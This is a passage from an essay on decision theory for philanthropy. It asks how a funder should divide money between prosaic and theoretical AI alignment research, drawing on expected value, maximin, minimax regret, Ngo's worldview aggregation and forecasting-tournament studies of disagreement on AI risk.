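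Other curves are possible. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a forum post, shows that if the cost-effectiveness of opportunities follows a power law, with a few excellent opportunities and many poor ones, returns follow a power law too. It also reports that Open Philanthropy used a curve of this kind for GiveWell's recommendations, with returns diminishing fairly slowly, but treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. The table applies several curves to the $100 million.

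| How returns diminish | Doubling the spending cuts the value of the next dollar by | Prosaic share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0% | 0% |
| Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell | 23% | 34% |
| Karnofsky's "ten times the money, twice the good" | 38% | 41% |
| Logarithmic | 50% | 44% |

One formula gives the split for every row except the linear one. If the value of the next dollar falls as x^(−η), where x is the amount already given to a worldview, each worldview's share is proportional to (credence × stakes)^(1/η). The value of η is 0.375 for Open Philanthropy's GiveWell curve, about 0.7 for Karnofsky's curve and 1 for the logarithmic curve.

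The three rows with diminishing returns give similar splits, so this funder needs only a rough idea of how returns diminish. The splits are similar partly because the two expected values, 0.7 and 0.9, happen to be close. If theoretical research were thirty times as valuable as prosaic research when its view was right, instead of three times, prosaic research would get 7% with logarithmic returns but only about 0.1% on the GiveWell curve.

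### When budgets set by credence match expected value

With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, maximizing expected value makes each share proportional to credence. Prosaic research gets 70% and theory gets 30%, the same split a funder would get by setting budgets by credence.

If either condition changes, the shares no longer match the credences. If the stakes are three times as high for theory, its share rises from 30% to 56%. If the stakes are equal but returns diminish more slowly, the likelier view's share exceeds its credence. It gets 77% on Karnofsky's curve, 91% on the curve for GiveWell, and all the money if returns are linear.

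The funder should also account for other donors' spending, because returns depend on what the whole field spends. Suppose the stakes are equal and returns are logarithmic, but other donors have already put $100 million into prosaic research and nothing into theory. The best split of the combined $200 million is $140 million for prosaic research and $60 million for theory. This funder should therefore give $40 million to prosaic research and $60 million to theory, even though it thinks the prosaic view is more likely.

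People sometimes state the credence rule more generally. The forum thread *Post on maximizing EV by diversifying w declining marginal* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as suggesting that there is a theorem about projects with logarithmic returns, where most of the impact will come from whichever project turns out best. As a first approximation, he thought, a funder should divide its money in proportion to its credence that each project is the best one. Michael St Jules replied that on one reasonable reading the theorem is false, because a funder only needs each project's expected returns if it has precise probabilities and funding one project doesn't affect the others. The $100 million example supports him, since theory has a 30% chance of being the best project but should get 56% of the money if returns are logarithmic. Kokotajlo's rule works if the best project would be worth about the same whichever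 one it turned out to be, which is again the condition of equal stakes.

Coefficient Giving can defend dividing money by credibility because it doubts that results can be compared on a single scale across its worldviews. A funder choosing between prosaic and theoretical research mostly can't use that defense, so it needs another reason to prefer a split that yields 76 units to an allocation that yields 90.

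### Preparing for the worst case

One such reason is that a funder may distrust the credences. The 70% in the example is only somebody's judgement, and the funder might prefer a rule that does tolerably well whichever view is right.

With maximin, the funder chooses the split with the best worst case. If it puts x million into prosaic research and returns are linear, it gets x units if the prosaic view is right and 3 × (100 − x) if the theoretical view is right. Shifting money can raise the lower figure until the two are equal, at x = 75. Prosaic research therefore gets 75% of the money, and the funder gets 75 units whichever view is right.

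Under minimax regret, the funder chooses the split that minimizes its largest possible regret, which is how far it falls short of the best choice it could have made. Suppose it spends x million dollars of its $100 million on prosaic research. If the prosaic view is right, spending everything on prosaic research would have been best, so the regret is 100 − x. If the theoretical view is right, the best choice would have yielded 300 units, so the regret is 300 − 3 × (100 − x) = 3x. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when 100 − x = 3x, which gives x = 25. Prosaic research therefore gets 25% of the money, and the funder never falls more than 75 units short.

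| Rule | Returns | Prosaic share | Depends on credences? | Depends on stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence alone | Any | 70% | Yes | No |
| Expected value | Linear | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Expected value | Logarithmic | 44% | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Linear | 75% | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Linear | 25% | No | Yes |

Two rules that both sound cautious thus give opposite splits, so wanting to be careful doesn't settle whether a project gets 75% or 25% of the money. The splits are always opposite when the stakes differ and each view's work is worthless if the other view is right. Under maximin, the funder gives most to the project with the smaller payoff, because that project needs more money to reach a decent result. Under minimax regret, it gives most to the project with the larger payoff, because more value is lost if that project is neglected.

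Each rule also has a practical weakness. Maximin can't guide the funder if there is some chance that neither kind of research works, because every split then has the same worst case of zero. Minimax regret still works then, but it depends heavily on the best case claimed for each project. If the theorists said their work could do thirty times as much good, and the funder accepted this as possible, prosaic research would get about 3%. This would be true however low the funder's credence in the theorists was, because the rule doesn't use credences.

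### Manski's case for diversifying

In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), the economist Charles Manski defends minimax regret as a rule for public policy. He imagines a disease, x-pox, that infects a whole community and kills everyone who goes untreated. There are two treatments, but only one works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. Manski thinks a reasonable person could argue for either policy.

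Manski's case for splitting becomes much stronger if the infection arrives in two waves. The agency can then see who survives the first wave and give everyone in the second the treatment that works. He calls this adaptive diversification and illustrates it with a school district considering a summer programme for pupils about to enter high school. Pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school without the programme, and could complete anywhere from 0 to 4 with it. The share of pupils that minimises maximum regret is the programme's possible gain divided by the full range of uncertainty, or (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0) = 32.5%. The district recalculates as results narrow the range, and the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%, when the district learns that the true figure is 3.1 years. Under maximin, the district would never have started the programme, because its worst possible result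 was 0 years, compared with 2.7 without it.

*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) gives the general formula. For treatments A and B, B's share is M(B)/(M(A) + M(B)), where M(B) is the most by which B could be better than A, and M(A) is the most by which A could be better than B. In the alignment example, theory could be ahead by 300 units and prosaic research by 100, so theory gets 300/400 = 75%, as before. Manski likes the rule because a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is. He proposes it for people who can't give a credible probability to each possibility, so a funder who trusts its 70% probability has less reason to use it.

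Manski's *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008) finds that when nobody knows whether an old policy or a new one is better, the minimax-regret choice is always to split between them, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections to treating people differently. Fixed costs matter to small funders. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time staff member on each cause, with one to three others who know enough to give useful feedback. A $100 million programme can easily afford that staffing, but a $500,000 programme cannot.

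Splitting the money has a further limit in the case of AI, because a catastrophe would strike everyone or no one. Manski similarly notes that a government could vary its carbon policies from household to household, but the effects on the climate wouldn't stay with those households, because "we inhabit one Earth." The health agency can guarantee that half the community survives x-pox, but no split of alignment money can guarantee that half the world survives. With its 75 units, the funder buys a somewhat lower probability of catastrophe.

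The argument from learning applies better to AI risk. If a funder supports both kinds of research, it can see which one makes progress and move its money later. But this helps only if the results are relevant to the systems that matter and arrive early enough to act on, and there may not be a second round of funding.

### Caution about one's own impact

A funder can also keep its credences and be risk-averse, which means preferring a sure amount of good to a gamble with the same average. For example, it could maximise the expected square root of the good it does, so that the first units of good count for more than later ones. In the $100 million example, with linear returns, this gives prosaic research 64% of the money. Using the logarithm instead makes the funder more risk-averse and raises the share to 70%. As risk aversion increases further, the share approaches the maximin answer of 75%.

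The logarithmic result is also a split by credence, and here the stakes don't affect it, because tripling the payoff from one theory adds the same constant to its logarithm however the funder divides the money. This gives another possible justification for credence-sized budgets. It doesn't require equal stakes or diminishing returns, but it does require that each view's work be worthless if the other is right and that the funder be risk-averse about its own contribution.

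Many donors seem to be cautious in this way. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give to a charity that distributes bed nets or one that treats parasitic worms. He thinks the nets are slightly better in expectation, but that each charity has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. Splitting the money might cut his chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%. That is a reason to split if Mustafa cares about avoiding failure himself, but much less clearly a reason for anyone who cares about the people with malaria or worms.

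Suppose a donor can pay for one of two treatments for two strangers. One has a 60% chance of saving both and a 40% chance of saving neither. The other is certain to save exactly one of them, decided by a coin toss. A sufficiently risk-averse donor picks the certain rescue, even though each stranger would have a 60% chance of living with the gamble and has only a 50% chance with the certain rescue. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, concludes more generally that people may be risk-averse on their own behalf but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others.

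Greaves and colleagues show that the trouble goes beyond such cases. Take a coin toss and two possible grants, with numbers adapted from one of their examples:

| How good the world is | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | 10 | 0 |
| Grant A | 20 | 10 |
| Grant B | 10 | 21 |

Grant A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands, while grant B adds either nothing or 21. A funder who is cautious about its own impact may well choose A. But the world is equally likely to end up at 10 or 20 with A, and at 10 or 21 with B, so anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B. B stochastically dominates A, meaning it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any level of goodness and a better chance of reaching some.

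Cautious funders can also undermine each other's aims. In another of the paper's examples, two people each choose between saving two lives for certain while causing a small harm, and taking a gamble that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. If both people gamble, they save four lives, as many as if both had chosen the certain option, and avoid causing the harm twice. Alignment funders could face a similar problem. Two foundations that each fund both kinds of research must each pay for two teams of grantmakers, although they could fund the same research if each specialised in one kind.

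The objection is especially strong for AI risk if the only possible outcomes are that a catastrophe happens or it doesn't. Suppose one unit of good in the $100 million example is a cut of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. By the funder's own credences, spending everything on theory cuts the risk by 0.9 points on average, and the maximin split cuts it by 0.75. With 8 billion people alive, the difference of 0.15 points means 12 million more expected deaths under the split. Risk aversion favours the split only if it concerns the funder's own impact rather than the fate of the world. When there are only two outcomes for the world, the less risky choice is the one that makes the catastrophe less likely, and the blended estimate already measures that likelihood.

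### Replies to the objection

One reply is that making a difference matters in its own right. Greaves and colleagues consider whether people with these preferences want their own lives to be more meaningful. They don't call such preferences wrong, but they deny that they are purely benevolent. That may excuse Mustafa, but a foundation that exists to reduce the risk of catastrophe would find it awkward to accept a higher risk for its own sense of achievement.

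Another reply is to repair the preferences. The forum post *Better difference-making views* proposes several changes, including no longer comparing outcomes state by state. The funder would instead list the possible outcomes from worst to best, with and without its grant, and compare the lists. This fixes the coin example. Without a grant the list is 0 and 10, grant A makes it 10 and 20, and grant B makes it 10 and 21, so B is better. But the change also removes the reason to split the alignment money, because when the only outcomes are catastrophe and survival, the better list is the one with the lower chance of catastrophe.

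Defenders of caution can also point out that risk neutrality has absurd consequences of its own. A game that pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on forever has an infinite expected payout, so a strictly risk-neutral player would give up any sum to play it once. This is a fair reason to doubt that expected value is always the right guide to tiny chances of enormous payoffs, but it has less force when the choice involves a 30% chance of a payoff three times as large.

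The most serious reply is that the funder doesn't have a credence as definite as 30%. With linear returns, all $100 million goes to theory if the funder's credence in the theoretical view is above 25%, and to prosaic research if it is below. It seems odd to move so much money because of a few percentage points that nobody can defend. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* suggests that a donor who is very undecided between several charities because it trusts none of its models of them should consider splitting its money about evenly. Greaves and colleagues would answer that aversion to this sort of ambiguity in one's own impact can also leave everyone with a worse result when several funders act on it.

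If the right credence is close to 25%, though, a funder who lands on the wrong side of the sudden switch loses little, because at exactly 25% every split does 75 units of good in expectation. The case for splitting is stronger when the plausible credences range widely, say from 5% to 60%. At 5%, spending everything on theory yields 15 units in expectation, when prosaic research would have yielded 95. At 60%, spending everything on prosaic research yields 40, when theory would have yielded 180.

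## Should a funder combine the views' beliefs or their plans?

A funder can't trust a blended estimate if its credence in the theoretical view could reasonably be anything from 5% to 60%. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022) that people in this position should combine rival views' recommendations instead of averaging their predictions. This is the most direct case for separate budgets in a dispute about facts, because its main argument applies even when both sides want the same things.

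Ngo uses "worldview" more loosely than Karnofsky did. He includes ideologies, scientific paradigms, moral theories, sets of rules of thumb and individual people's outlooks, as long as someone can work out what each one implies without consulting any other. He agrees that merging them all into one coherent picture would be ideal, but his proposal is for people who lack the time, information or ability to do so.

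### Averaging first or planning first

Under what Ngo calls the epistemic approach, a funder rates how accurate each view's claims have been, then averages the views' probabilities for each important claim, weighted by those ratings. It uses the averages to choose grants. If the funder trusts two groups equally, and one estimates an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2035 while the other estimates 20%, the funder plans for a 50% chance.

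Under the policy approach, the funder instead rates how useful each view's *advice* has been. It works out what overall plan someone who held each view would follow, and which decisions would matter most to that person. It then combines the plans, giving higher-rated views more influence and giving each view more influence over the decisions that matter most to the people who hold it.

Ngo imagines a parliament in which each view has a delegate, with votes in proportion to the view's weight. The delegates spread their votes over possible policies, and each policy's chance of winning is proportional to the votes it receives. Splitting a budget is a simpler version of this idea. If a funder gives theorists $3 million and experimenters $7 million and lets each group plan its own grants, the groups don't have to agree on any probabilities.

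Karnofsky drew a related distinction on GiveWell's blog in 2014. In "sequence thinking", a person builds one model of a decision, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. In "cluster thinking", the person looks at the decision from several perspectives, works out which choice each one supports, and weighs those conclusions against each other. An uncertain perspective gets limited weight, however high the stakes it implies. Cluster thinking normally ends in a single decision, whereas the policy approach can leave two groups following different plans.

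### What averaging can lose

Ngo's example is a student deciding whether to apply to MIT. On one view, the student will probably get in but regret going. On the other, the student will almost certainly be rejected but would be happy there. Suppose the first view implies a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of being happy there if admitted, and the second implies the reverse. Both views then imply a 9% chance of getting in and being happy. But if the student averages the views' answers to each question separately, both averages are 50%, and multiplying them gives a 25% chance of getting in and being happy, which is much higher than either view implies.

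The same mistake can make a good plan look hopeless. Suppose a foundation is considering a $5 million institute for theoretical alignment, which will succeed only if three assumptions hold: current training methods will become unsafe as AI systems grow more capable, mathematicians can find a sounder design, and AI companies will adopt it. Theorists think each assumption has a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones do, while experimenters put each of those chances at 10%. The foundation finds the two groups equally credible. It could instead spend the $5 million on stress-testing, which both groups expect to yield 15 units of good.

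| Method | Institute's chance of success | Success must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Use the theorists' estimate alone | 72.9% | 21 units |
| Average the two groups' final estimates | 36.5% | 41 units |
| Average each assumption, then multiply | 12.5% | 120 units |

If success would be worth 60 units, a foundation that averages the views' probabilities for each assumption separately rejects the institute, while one that averages their final estimates funds it. The second method is right because the assumptions are linked, which the first method ignores. If the theorists turn out to be right about training methods, the foundation has reason to trust them more about the rest and should raise its probability for the next assumption from 50% to 82%.

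If success were worth only 30 units, neither average would favour the institute. The theorists would still expect about 22 units from it, so they would fund it if they had their own budget. By the foundation's own credences, this would be a mistake, because the institute yields about 11 expected units and stress-testing yields 15. The example therefore supports separate budgets over careless averaging, but not over careful averaging.

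Ngo anticipates this reply. He thinks people mostly use the careless version, and cites Greg Lewis, who defends deferring to the balance of other people's opinions on "virtually all" beliefs. He also thinks final estimates are hard to combine. If one group wants to change the culture and another wants to do technical research, there may be no obvious unit for comparing their results. Alignment funders can use the probability of a catastrophe as a unit, but estimating how much a theorem or an experiment changes that probability takes a long chain of guesses.

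When views have no shared scale, one proposal is to rescale each view's scores to the same mean and variance before adding them up. Ngo objects that the result depends on how finely someone divides the options. Suppose that on one view a weekend in Paris scores 10 and staying at home scores 0, which gives a standard deviation of 5. If the trip is instead listed as three options that differ only in the train or plane taken, each scoring 10, the standard deviation falls to about 4.3. After rescaling, the gap between Paris and home counts for 15% more, even though the view's original scores for them are the same.

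### Giving way to other people

Averaging also makes it hard for people to act on their own opinions. Suppose a grantmaker thinks a project has an 80% chance of working, and 20 equally trustworthy colleagues each put it at 5%. The average of all 21 estimates is below 9%. A grantmaker who handles every disagreement this way will almost never back an unusual idea. Lewis accepts this conclusion, but Ngo expects most people to find it counterintuitive. That reaction alone is a weak argument against averaging, since 20 colleagues who have looked at the project independently may well be right.

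His better argument is that people do more good in the long run by developing and applying one view they understand very well than by following several they half understand. *Dangers of deference* (2022) gives a reason for this. Borrowed opinions come without the detailed reasoning behind them, so they are poor guides to action and people can't update them correctly. For example, a foundation might adopt the theorists' 73% and then learn that AI companies will reject any design that slows training. The theorists would know whether a faster variant of their design could work, but the foundation has only the number, so it can't tell how far to lower it.

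*Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) distinguishes between deferring to people about facts and deferring to them about what to do. A foundation that gives theorists their own budget defers to them about how to spend it, and can do so without believing them.

Ngo thinks other people's views deserve less influence partly because outsiders struggle to apply them. This is a weaker reason for a large foundation to favour its own view, because it can hire people who hold the other views and know how to apply them. For such a funder, his argument supports giving budgets to more views. An individual donor who can't hire anyone has a better reason to stick with the view they know.

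Ngo also worries about groups in which people adopt an opinion because everyone else has it. If one forecaster works out a date for transformative AI and nine colleagues copy it, a funder who polls all ten may count one piece of evidence ten times. He thinks the policy approach encourages people to develop their own views instead, which gives everyone more views to draw on.

### Judging a view by its advice

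Accurate forecasters don't always give the best advice. Someone who never believes extreme claims will usually be right, but Ngo notes that extreme claims are also the most likely to lead to extreme opportunities. Suppose a funder receives 100 bold proposals that cost $1 million each. Five would produce 50 units of good each and the rest nothing, while an ordinary grant of the same size produces 1 unit. A sceptic who rejects all the bold proposals judges 95 of them correctly and gets 100 units from ordinary grants instead. A believer who funds them all gets 250 units, despite being right about only five.

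People can also be overconfident and still rank the options correctly. In the earlier choice between funding stress-testing and funding doctoral students, stress-testing is better if the credence in short timelines is above about 53%. Someone who is 95% confident in short timelines when the evidence supports only 60% therefore gives the same advice as a well-calibrated forecaster.

This works less well when a funder has to decide how much to give. In the $100 million example with logarithmic returns, a 70% credence in the prosaic view gave prosaic research 44% of the money. A 95% credence would give it 86%. So overconfidence can distort the size of a budget even when it doesn't change the ranking of projects, which is a reason not to let each group's own confidence determine its share.

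Ngo would still look at forecasting records, but as indirect evidence about the quality of advice. He would give more credit for novel predictions that were right in direction than for precise calibration, because a correct prediction that most people reject can reveal neglected opportunities. Berger's remark that people with short timelines had predicted much better than he had may be evidence of this kind. A funder would still need to check whether the grants those people recommended did any good.

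That is hard to find out, and Ngo concedes that people have much less data about advice than about predictions. A funder that enters only one of a dozen fields could check a view's predictions about all twelve, but it can't easily judge the view's plans for the other eleven. Judging plans is even harder for alignment funders, because they can't observe whether a grant prevented a catastrophe or what a rejected project would have achieved.

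To rate one view's advice as more useful than another's, a funder also needs a standard of usefulness. If the standard is how much the advice reduces the probability of catastrophe, the funder has to estimate that reduction, which is the kind of judgement the policy approach was supposed to avoid. It may still find one overall judgement about a group easier than hundreds of judgements about separate claims.

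### Combining the plans

Ngo discusses three other problems with his approach and thinks none of them is a strong objection.

Plans can be harder to combine than probabilities. If some people are sure a group should go left, others are sure it should go right, and both sides think the choice is vital, any decision will look terrible to somebody. Ngo thinks this happens mainly in toy examples. Real decisions usually involve many options, so people can look for a compromise that gives each view's supporters most of what they care about most, even if nobody can specify a formal procedure for finding it. Money is an easy case because each side can spend its share on what it wants most. If ten times the money does only twice the good, as Karnofsky guesses, a group with half the budget achieves 81% of what it would with all of it.

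This answer works only if the funder can divide the decision. If an institute costs $5 million and the theorists' share is $3 million, they can't open part of it, though they might save up for the rest. A foundation also can't split its decision whether to endorse a moratorium on training larger AI models.

Fixed weights create a different problem, because a view may matter more in some situations than in others. For example, a foundation with close ties to AI companies may be unusually well placed to fund prosaic research. Supporters of that research would accept less influence elsewhere in return for more influence there. Ngo suggests imagining a deal that representatives of the views would make before knowing which world they would end up in. They would trade away influence over unlikely worlds and unimportant people for influence where it matters more. Negotiable reinforcement learning,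 a formal account of how one AI system could serve several people with different beliefs, involves similar trades. In Ngo's picture, a funder that weights the views today is trying to estimate how much influence such a deal would have given each of them. He says it is still an open problem how to construct the deal in detail.

The remaining worry is that the policy approach is too complicated. Representatives need to understand each other's views very well to bargain well, but people only need this approach because they lack that understanding. Those who do have it might use it to threaten each other or misrepresent their priorities. Ngo replies that people who can't understand each other's views may still do better by merging plans than by merging beliefs, partly because negotiation comes naturally to humans. He expects the approach to be most useful for simple negotiations over a handful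 of decisions. A funder with fixed budgets avoids most of the bargaining but gives up whatever the groups could have gained from it.

### Sealed boxes

One commenter on the essay liked the problem but thought the policy approach was the wrong way to solve it. The commenter argued that, in practice, most worldviews consist of a few constraints on how the world works and imply little about anything else. Two views rarely both make strong claims about the same question, so people can combine them by using each where it applies. The direct conflicts that do arise mostly concern unfamiliar situations. Averaging goes wrong because it takes each view's probabilities without examining the reasoning behind them. The policy approach hides even more of that reasoning, since the funder receives only a finished plan.

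Ngo accepted this for models from particular academic disciplines, such as economics and biology, but he had broader outlooks in mind. An environmentalist may know few details about the economy, and a neoliberal may know few details about the environment, yet each is confident that the details will prove their own side right. He also agreed that opening the boxes works better when people can do it, but he was asking where they should spend their effort when they can't open them all.

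The two then discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that alignment is extremely difficult. He makes few strong predictions about the separate factors involved, but thinks that no combination of them would solve the problem. The commenter saw this as a simple constraint that other people could use, and thought it more valuable than Yudkowsky's predictions or recommendations taken without the reasoning behind them. Ngo answered that Paul Christiano, a more optimistic alignment researcher, thinks some combination would work. Combining the two claims into one worldview quickly leads to a contradiction that is not easy to resolve. People who first work out the plan that follows from each claim may find that the plans are almost entirely consistent.

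The commenter replied that people should stay aware of the contradiction. Suppose one general rule implies that alignment will be hard and another implies that a familiar method will solve it. If both rules have worked well on other problems, one of them must fail here, and people may have to admit that they don't know which. They can make progress by studying how, why and when each rule works. Forcing an answer without doing that makes their beliefs less accurate.

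Ngo said he also opposed forced answers, and that this was his objection to averaging credences. In his view, the policy approach includes looking for a plan that fits both Yudkowsky's and Christiano's claims. For simplicity, his essay had focused on the extreme case in which people have almost no ability to resolve their disagreements. The commenter conceded that they might largely agree, but still thought that sealed boxes were the main problem with deferring to others and that the essay hadn't emphasized this enough. They never settled how often people are in Ngo's extreme case. The commenter thought that even people with little time can often open the boxes if they know roughly how.

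### What a funder gains by opening them

An alignment funder who examines the beliefs behind each view would look for where the theorists and experimenters disagree. They might agree about every result on present models and disagree only about whether the same training will work on systems far more capable than their trainers. The funder could then pay for experiments on that question, for example by having a weak model supervise the training of a much stronger one. The two groups might not have chosen this project with their separate budgets.

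Such work could be very valuable. In the $100 million example with linear returns, a funder that learns nothing more does best by spending everything on theory, for 90 expected units. If it knew which view was right, each million dollars would yield 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 units on average. It could therefore spend almost $44 million on finding out and still expect more than 90 units, provided that the research settled the question in time.

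Research rarely settles such questions, though. The 2023 project on AI risk made a serious attempt to examine the reasoning behind each group's views, and it located several of the disagreements without bringing the two groups much closer. The commenter was right that people can locate a disagreement this way, but they may have to act long before they resolve it, as Ngo argued.

In his follow-up, *Meta-rationality and frames* (2023), Ngo calls Open Philanthropy's separate budgets a central example of his approach because worldviews "each value very different things". The values behind two kinds of alignment research differ less, so the case for combining plans in that setting depends almost entirely on how poorly the funder understands the views.

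A foundation with a month to allocate its money and no staff who can follow the theorists' mathematics is close to the situation Ngo describes. It would probably do better to give some theorists a budget than to guess the probability of each assumption in their plans. A foundation that has worked with both groups for years and can explain why they expect different results has less need to keep the plans separate. It can compare final estimates for each project and account for the links between assumptions. It may still want theorists to design the theoretical grants, because they know how the parts of a plan depend on each other. It can do this whether the theorists' share of the money is 5% or 60%.

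## How should the views be counted and weighted?

The size of the budget a foundation gives theorists depends on which other views it counts and how it divides the money among all of them.

Suppose a foundation divides $90 million equally among people who favour prosaic research, people who favour theoretical research and people who would rather fund AI policy. Each group gets $30 million. Some theorists then point out that they want to prove theorems about learning algorithms, while others want to work out what it means for a machine to have a goal. These research programmes rest on different assumptions, so the foundation lists them as separate views. Each of the four views now gets $22.5 million, and the theorists' combined share has risen from a third to half, even though nobody has learned anything new about whether theory works.

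Suppose instead that the foundation weights the views by credence, with 50% for prosaic research, 20% for theory and 30% for policy. If it splits theory into two views, it also has to split the 20%, perhaps into 12% and 8%.

| Rule | Prosaic | Theoretical | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, theory listed once | $30m | $30m | $30m |
| Equal shares, theory listed as two views | $22.5m | $45m | $22.5m |
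| Credence, theory listed once | $45m | $18m | $27m |
| Credence, theory listed as two views | $45m | $18m | $27m |

Open Philanthropy's 2018 update started with two disagreements, one about animals and one about the long-term future, which combine into four worldviews. It then treated the two long-termist worldviews as nearly the same. If each worldview had received an equal share, merging those two would have cut long-termism's share of the money from half to a third.

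Weighting views by credence prevents a view's total funding from changing when it is split in two, but only if the funder uses no other rule. Many funders would also want to guarantee every view a minimum budget, enough to hire someone. Suppose a funder with $100 million gives each of three views $5 million and divides the rest by credence. A view with 10% credence gets $13.5 million. If its supporters persuade the funder to list it as two views with 5% each, the two together get $18 million. With a cutoff, splitting a view can instead reduce its funding. If views below 5% get nothing, a view with 8% loses all its funding when it is split into two views with 4% each.

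Credences can also depend on the wording of the options. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that AI researchers give substantially different answers to differently worded questions about the same milestone. A funder can at least check that its credences in the parts of a view add up to its credence in the whole.

### What the weights could measure

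The 2018 update called an equal split "blunt and unprincipled" but useful as a starting point. When views disagree about facts, an equal split amounts to treating them as equally likely, whatever the evidence.

The update suggested weighting a worldview by the chance that the funder would endorse it after long reflection. This differs slightly from credence, the obvious replacement, and helps people who distrust their present instincts. The update's author was instinctively sceptical of giving great weight to future generations, but saw a substantial chance of eventually being persuaded.

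For a careful forecaster, the two weights should often be the same. If a funder is equally likely to have a 10% or a 50% credence in theory after reflection, its credence today should be 30%. The weights differ when reflection wouldn't produce certainty. Suppose the funder expects to be 70% confident in prosaic research however long it thinks. It is then sure to endorse prosaic research as the likelier view, so on one reading of the rule, theory gets nothing, even though the funder would still give it a 30% chance of being right.

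The update also considered adjusting for how much is at stake under each worldview. In its example, a funder has an 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, but B's opportunities are 1,000 times as good if B is correct. Multiplying credence by stakes gives A 0.8 and B 200, so B would get 99.6% of the money. The update anticipated a compromise in which B would get more than 20% but less than 99.6%. It gave no formula, so the last row below shows one possible compromise.

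| Weight | Worldview A | Worldview B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% |
| Credence | 80% | 20% |
| Credence × stakes | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Halfway between the last two | 40% | 60% |

When the stakes differ this much, credence has little effect on the shares. If the funder's credence in B fell from 20% to 2%, B would still get 95% of the budget if the funder multiplied credence by stakes, and about 49% under the compromise. A funder that adjusts for stakes should therefore examine the figure of 1,000 at least as closely as the 20%, and not just accept it from B's supporters. Where the views share a scale, the best shares also depend on how fast returns diminish, as the $100 million example showed.

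The funder also has to combine its staff's opinions. Open Philanthropy considered collecting everyone's inputs and reporting the medians, but this can produce odd results. Suppose three staff members divide their credence among prosaic research, theory and policy as 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70. The medians are 20, 20 and 10, which add up to only 50. If the funder scales them up to 100%, policy gets 20%, although the average credence in it is 30%. The median doesn't reflect how strongly the third person favours policy. An average would, but it would also let a manager change the weights by hiring more people who share the manager's views.

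### Who gets a budget?

Nobody proposes funding every view. Some are cruel, and many have such a weak case that funding them would waste money that stronger views could use. But if a funder admits only the views it finds well argued, it is judging every rival by its own standards, and it may end up with a much narrower range of opinion than it meant to cover. It could instead admit views according to how many people hold them, but popularity is weak evidence, especially when supporters have copied each other.

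A more practical test is whether accepting a view would change how the money is spent. Open Philanthropy could merge its long-termist worldviews because they had much the same practical implications. Similarly, two groups of alignment researchers who would fund the same 20 projects for different reasons don't need separate budgets.

A view's budget may also be too small to spend well. The 2018 update estimated that in some policy causes a funder needs about $20 million a year to attract the best staff and grantees, although less is enough in others. At $20 million each, a programme spending $100 million a year could support at most five budgets. If budgets were proportional to credence, a view with a 10% credence would get only $10 million. The funder could save that view's money for several years, or give it to an existing organisation that shares the view.

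### What argument does to the disagreement

A funder might not need to count and weight the views if it could get their supporters to talk until they agreed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, has tried this on AI risk more thoroughly than anyone else.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on 169 superforecasters and specialists who were brought together in 2022 to discuss threats to humanity. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Four months of discussion and rewards for persuasive arguments barely changed either group's views.

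Critics suspected that the superforecasters hadn't understood the case for worrying. The Institute's 2023 project, which included 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics, was partly a response. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project in full. Participants wrote out their reasons on a private forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. On each call they had to summarise the other person's view and then look for events that would change their minds.

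| Group | Median risk by 2100, before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small changes in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each side could give the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

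Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Field surveyed 111 people with machine-learning experience, mostly academics, and found that those who knew the least about AI safety were the least worried. For example, 41% of people unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the topic well. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the influence could run the other way. Field also gave participants one of four short articles to read, and none clearly changed their views. A five-minute reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 project typically spent 80 hours on the subject and didn't change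 their minds much either, which makes Field's explanation harder to accept.

This stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done joint research with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Many of the last group thought they had learned when each theory holds. A funder might find that knowledge more useful than a compromise.

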